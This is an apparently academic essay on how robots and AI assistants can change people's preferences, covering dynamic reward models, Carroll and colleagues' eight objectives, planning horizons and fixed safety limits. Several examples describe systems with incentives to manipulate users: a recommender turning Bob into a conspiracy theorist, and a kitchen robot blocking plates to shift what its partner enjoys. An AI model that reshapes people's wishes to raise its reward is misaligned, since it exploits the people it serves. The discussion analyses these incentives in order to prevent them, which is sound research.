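As in an ordinary Markov decision process, $S$ contains the states and $A$ the actions. The model adds $\Theta$, a set of states of mind $\theta$, each with its own reward function $R_\theta$. A state of mind includes anything that affects how the person evaluates the robot's behaviour, such as beliefs, emotions and preferences. The transition function $T(s',\theta' \mid s,\theta,a)$ gives the joint probability of the next state and the next state of mind, so an action can change both.

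Let $J_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ when $R_\theta$ scores every step. A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy maximises $J_\theta$ for every state of mind $\theta$ the person could reach. The ward is ambiguous because A is best at a weight of 0.5 and B is best at 2. If the weight could only fall from 2 to 1.5, B would be best throughout, and nobody would have to choose between the staff's earlier and later wishes.

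If the engineer adds the staff's current weight to the robot's state and uses one reward function that depends on it, that function still needs a single number for the trip on which the weight falls from 2 to 0.5. The trip scores −10 by the old weight and −5.5 by the new one. Using the weight at the start of each trip produces the robot that takes A until people stop minding. Carroll and colleagues prove that any rule for scoring whole histories can become an ordinary reward if the state includes the history, but somebody has to choose the rule first.

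### Three steps with a personal trainer

In one of their examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which makes her energised at the next step, or do nothing, which leaves her tired or lets her become tired again. Her rewards depend on her state of mind:

| Diana's state of mind | Trainer does nothing | Trainer nudges her |
|---|---|---|
| Tired | 10 | −100 |
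| Energised | −100 | 100 |

Each row also expresses a view about the times when she is in the other state. When energised, Diana wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Starting from tired, two plans over three steps score as follows:

| Plan | Tired Diana scores every step | Energised Diana scores every step | Diana scores each step as she is at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing three times | 30 | −300 | 30 |
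| Nudge three times | −300 | 300 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

Scoring each step by what she wants at that step favours nudging, because the first nudge changes her wishes so that she scores the rest highly. Over two steps, nudging would total 0 and doing nothing would total 20, so nudging has the higher total only from the third step.

If the reward at every step depends on Diana's initial wishes, the trainer leaves her alone when she starts out tired. When she starts out energised, it nudges her every time, and if something tires her halfway through, it keeps nudging her despite her objections. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. A reward that an engineer fits to people's answers once and then freezes works in much the same way. Asking people again later may not help, because the system may have kept them wanting the same things.

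Many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana. But the same numbers also describe Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob objects at first, becomes a conspiracy theorist after seeing them, and then wants more. Most people would say that the system should leave Bob alone. Because the actions, rewards and transitions are identical in the two cases, a rule that uses only those can't recommend nudging Diana and leaving Bob alone. The model could be extended to include whatever makes the cases different. Carroll and colleagues accept that this would help in principle, but doubt that anyone could reliably elicit all of it as rewards.

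### Eight objectives

They compare eight ways of choosing whose evaluation counts:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Tired Diana | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Nudge | It pays to turn people into easier ones to please |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Nudge | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Leave alone | Locks in old wishes, and can still change the person |
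| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Leave alone | Gives up on improving on that path, and can still change the person |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how their wishes develop | Leave alone | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Leave alone | Less capable, and still allows influence that pays at once |
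| Privileged reward | One state of mind that the designer treats as correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to make the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach | Leave alone | Often allows only inaction |

The real-time objective can favor influencing a person even when their original and influenced selves both prefer the system to do nothing. Suppose the original self gives 5 points when the system does nothing and 0 when it influences them, while the influenced self gives 25 and 20, respectively. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15 points, but influencing the person twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The objective treats 20 points from the influenced self as better than 5 from the original self, although there is no evidence that the two selves use the same scale.

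A system that serves a person's initial wishes can also change that person. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write. He then comes to hate being a poet, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still serves his original wish.

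ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It accepts a policy $\pi$ only if every reachable state of mind rates it at least as highly as having the system do nothing:

$$J_\theta(\pi) \ge J_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for one state of mind without making things worse for another. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor's future cook self and future teacher self disagree about which career is better, but both prefer either one to staying stuck, so the system may encourage either. In Diana's and Bob's cases, the different states of mind share no such preference, so the rule permits only inaction.

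These examples prove that each objective can fail, but a handful of invented cases can't show how often. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system already knows every reward function and how each action changes the person. A real robot would have to learn both, and its designers would still have to choose an objective.

### Planning less far ahead

A shorter planning horizon removes some reasons to influence people. Some kinds of influence take many steps, so a system that plans over fewer can't discover them. In other cases the system could influence someone but wouldn't have time to benefit, as with Diana over two steps. The delivery robot would also stay on B if it planned only one day ahead.

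Carroll and colleagues consider simple DR-MDPs with two reward functions, no randomness and no way to return to the first reward function after switching to the second. They prove that if the average reward per step after the switch is higher than the best average without it, causing the switch is optimal under the real-time objective once the horizon is long enough.

A system with a short horizon ignores delayed harm. Clickbait earns a recommender system an immediate click but later loses the user's trust, so a system that looks only one step ahead chooses clickbait. Avoiding this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon might let the system discover ways to make users addicted. In one constructed example, influencing the user becomes possible at a horizon of two steps and benefits the system at horizons from six to 15, but not at 16. An engineer who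 tested only a few horizons could easily miss that range.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. Suppose the delivery robot always picks the trip with the highest predicted satisfaction score for the whole month, and the engineer regularly retrains the predictor on the results. The robot makes only one choice at a time, but the predictions include later effects. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate, repeated retraining of this kind leads to the same policy as long-term planning.

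### What carries over to robots

Most of these examples involve software assistants and recommender systems, which change people by choosing what they see. A robot can also change people by blocking their way or taking over part of their work. Carroll and colleagues give an example in a simulated kitchen based on the game Overcooked, where a person and a robot make soup together. The person enjoys putting onions in pots and delivering plates, in proportions $\theta$ and $1-\theta$. Each onion moves $\theta$ halfway to 1, and each plate moves it halfway to 0.

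A soup needs three onions but only one plate, so someone who enjoys only onions gets 3 points of enjoyment per soup and someone who enjoys only plates gets 1. If the person initially enjoys only plates, a robot with the real-time objective has a reason to block the plates until they turn to onions. After three onions, $\theta$ is already 0.875. A robot that serves the initial preference has a reason to keep the person away from onions, even when one more would help finish a soup. This is a thought experiment, but the robot could do either by simply standing in the way, without any ability to persuade.

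Robots that learn from corrections often have no incentive to change what a person wants. The arm that Bajcsy and colleagues built, for example, plans each time as if its current estimate of the person's wishes will hold for the rest of the task, so it gains nothing by making the person easier to please. It may still change their wishes as a side effect, and then serve the changed wishes. The risk is greater when an engineer trains a policy on months of ratings or complaints, because that training can reward whatever makes people complain less, including changes to what they want.

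There is little evidence on how long robots' effects on what people want last. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) reports online and in-person studies in which methods for steering people's behaviour worked over a handful of interactions, then failed as people adapted. Although these results concern what people do rather than what they want, they are a reason to doubt any model in which an action always affects people in the same way.

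A change in wishes may also be reasonable. A nurse might accept closer passes because she has learned that the robot brakes reliably, in which case her beliefs have changed but her values may not have. She might also have given up complaining. Either would lower the weight on distance that the robot infers from her behaviour. The hospital could keep a similar ward without the robot to help show whether the robot caused the change, but it would have to talk to her to find out why.

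Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue for judging how people's wishes develop, as well as whether a system satisfies them. They want people's wishes to remain coherent, rest on sound information and be endorsed on reflection. Requiring sound information would help distinguish Diana from Bob the conspiracy theorist. Endorsement alone wouldn't, because Bob might sincerely endorse what happened to him. They also cite research showing that the wording of a question affects the preferences people state, and that choosing an option can make people value it more, especially when their preference was weak. A robot that asks nurses about close passes may therefore influence the answer it is trying to learn.

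### When help creates new goals

A robot can change what people do without changing what they value. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) consider a busy person who always makes scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns for breakfast. Once a household robot takes over the toast and hash browns, the person has time to make a vegetable omelette, which was never in the records the robot learned from.

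Let $V(\pi,g)$ be the value to the user, minus the user's effort, when the robot follows policy $\pi$ and the user pursues goals $g$. Let $g_0$ be the recorded goals, $H(\pi)$ the goals the user adopts in response to the robot, and $\pi_{\text{off}}$ the policy that is best for the recorded goals. Patel and Chernova prove that

$$\max_{\pi} V(\pi, H(\pi)) \ \ge\ V(\pi_{\text{off}}, H(\pi_{\text{off}}))$$

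The maximum on the left is taken over a set of policies that includes $\pi_{\text{off}}$, so it can't be lower than the value of $\pi_{\text{off}}$. The difference between the two sides is the value the robot loses by being tuned to old goals.

Suppose that, for the recorded breakfasts, help with toast and hash browns is worth 10 points and help with toast and chopping vegetables is worth 6. The tuned robot makes hash browns. If either kind of help now frees enough time for an omelette, raising the values to 11 and 15, the tuned robot scores 4 points less than if it chopped vegetables. The user is still better off than in the recorded breakfasts, so an engineer who only checked for improvement wouldn't notice the loss.

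The loss is zero if the user's goals don't respond to the robot, that is, if $H(\pi) = g_0$ for every policy. Patel and Chernova's claim that the loss is nonzero precisely when the user adapts seems too strong, because the robot loses value only when another policy would serve the new goals better. If the user spent the free time reading and still wanted toast and hash browns, the old policy could remain the best.

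Omelettes are less puzzling than Diana's nudges, because the user may have preferred them all along and lacked the time. The robot should help with the omelette. In the hospital, nurses who no longer have to fetch supplies might spend the time helping patients walk along route A. The robot's success would then put more people in its way, and it would need to take route B more often, even if people minded close passes no more than before.

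Patel and Chernova also tested robots with a user who reacts to them. In simulated homes, a language model playing the user could accept what the robot did with an object, undo it or move the object elsewhere. On a scale where 1 is perfect, two earlier methods scored 0.63 and 0.68 against fixed recordings, but 0.22 and 0.002 with the reacting user. The second method increased the number of actions the user had to take by about 160%. Patel and Chernova's own method, GAP, reduced the user's actions by 18%, partly because it learned from rejected help. In a separate test with a scripted user, leaving the rejected actions out of GAP's training data made the reduction 14 percentage points smaller.

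However, the simulated users never adopted new goals, so the experiments show what happens when a robot ignores people's reactions but do not measure the size of the loss in the theorem.

### Owners, users and bystanders

Even if everyone's wishes stayed the same, they would conflict. The hospital that owns the delivery robot may want fast deliveries, while the nurses want fewer interruptions and visitors want it to keep its distance. The manufacturer may want to limit wear on the motors, and a regulator may want evidence that the robot is safe. Methods that learn separate rewards for groups of users can represent these disagreements, but they don't determine whose wishes should prevail.

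Knox and colleagues face the same problem with self-driving cars. They suggest either writing many rewards for different settings or giving a single policy information about its setting. They found no research on measuring how well a reward serves the people concerned, so even an engineer with a perfect list of those people would have no accepted way to compare two rewards.

For robots in homes, Patel and Chernova suggest some hierarchy of control or ownership, with fixed legal and ethical constraints at the top. They note that relatives, caregivers, doctors and the law may also impose requirements, and they regard a conflict between a caregiver's wishes and the user's as an ethical problem. The fixed constraints settle some cases, but the law is unlikely to specify how many minutes a robot should delay a meal to avoid passing close to a nurse once.

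ParetoUD wouldn't settle whose wishes count either if the hospital applied it across different people. A visitor who dislikes the robot and gains nothing from its deliveries would prefer it to stay in the storeroom, and that one objection would rule out every trip. Somebody needs the authority to impose small burdens on some people for the benefit of others.

One reasonable arrangement would let the staff of each ward set the weight on close passes for their own corridor, since they have to step aside. The hospital could decide which deliveries are urgent enough to override it. Patients and visitors can't change the settings, so someone would have to represent them. The hospital should also record who made each change, because otherwise an engineer who sees a new weight can't tell whether the staff changed their minds or someone else set it.

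### Limits that users cannot change

A designer can keep safety limits separate from the reward and let people adjust only their preferences:

$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t R_w(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_j(s_t,a_t) \le d_j \ \text{ for all } j \text{ and } t, \qquad w \in W$$

Each $c_j$ is a measured quantity, such as contact force or speed near a person, and $d_j$ is its limit. Users choose the weights $w$ from an approved range $W$.

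A large penalty for speeding doesn't give the same protection as a fixed speed limit, which rules out speeding whatever the weights are. Suppose the robot loses 10 points for driving too fast near a patient, and doing so would save 2 minutes. If each minute is worth 1 point, the robot slows down. If a user in a hurry raises the value of a minute to 6 points, speeding gains 12 points and loses 10, so the robot speeds.

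Nguyen and colleagues apply the same idea to humanoids that update themselves after deployment. Every proposed update must stay inside a safe region. A learned world model checks the update before the robot adopts it, and people oversee the process. The survey found that existing systems don't explicitly prevent updates from removing safety-critical abilities, and that current safeguards largely overlook changes to the robot's body. Verification is also shifting from people to world models, so an error in the model could let an unsafe update through.

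The case for preventing users from changing some limits is strongest when somebody else bears the risk. A nurse in a hurry shouldn't be able to accept a dangerous speed on behalf of a patient who is learning to walk again. People may also want protection from their own later wishes. Carroll and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to order fast food. If users can relax a limit, a robot trained on long-term reward might benefit from influencing them, for example by getting staff used to close passes so that they lower the minimum passing distance. Fixed limits also give testers something definite to check.

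The case against permanent limits is that they are a small version of reward lock-in, since they preserve a judgement that may have been wrong or may go out of date. A one-metre minimum distance would protect people in a corridor but prevent the same robot from handing a patient a cup. A limit can also fail without anybody noticing, for example if the detector doesn't count patients on trolleys. Alice may have good reasons for changing her mind, and an assistant that refuses her overrules a competent adult about her own dinner. Carroll and colleagues warn that commercial pressures will often conflict with users' well-being. A manufacturer could describe a setting as a safety limit when it mainly reduces repair costs.

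The arguments for fixed limits are convincing for injuries to other people, but much weaker for comfort, convenience and risks that a competent user takes alone. Even a limit on injuries needs a way to be revised, with evidence, new testing and a say for the people it protects. The hospital could let staff tighten a limit immediately but require a review before anyone loosens it. Tightening isn't always safe, though. If a ward raises the minimum distance to three metres in a two-metre corridor, the robot can't pass anyone, and a patient's medicine may arrive late.
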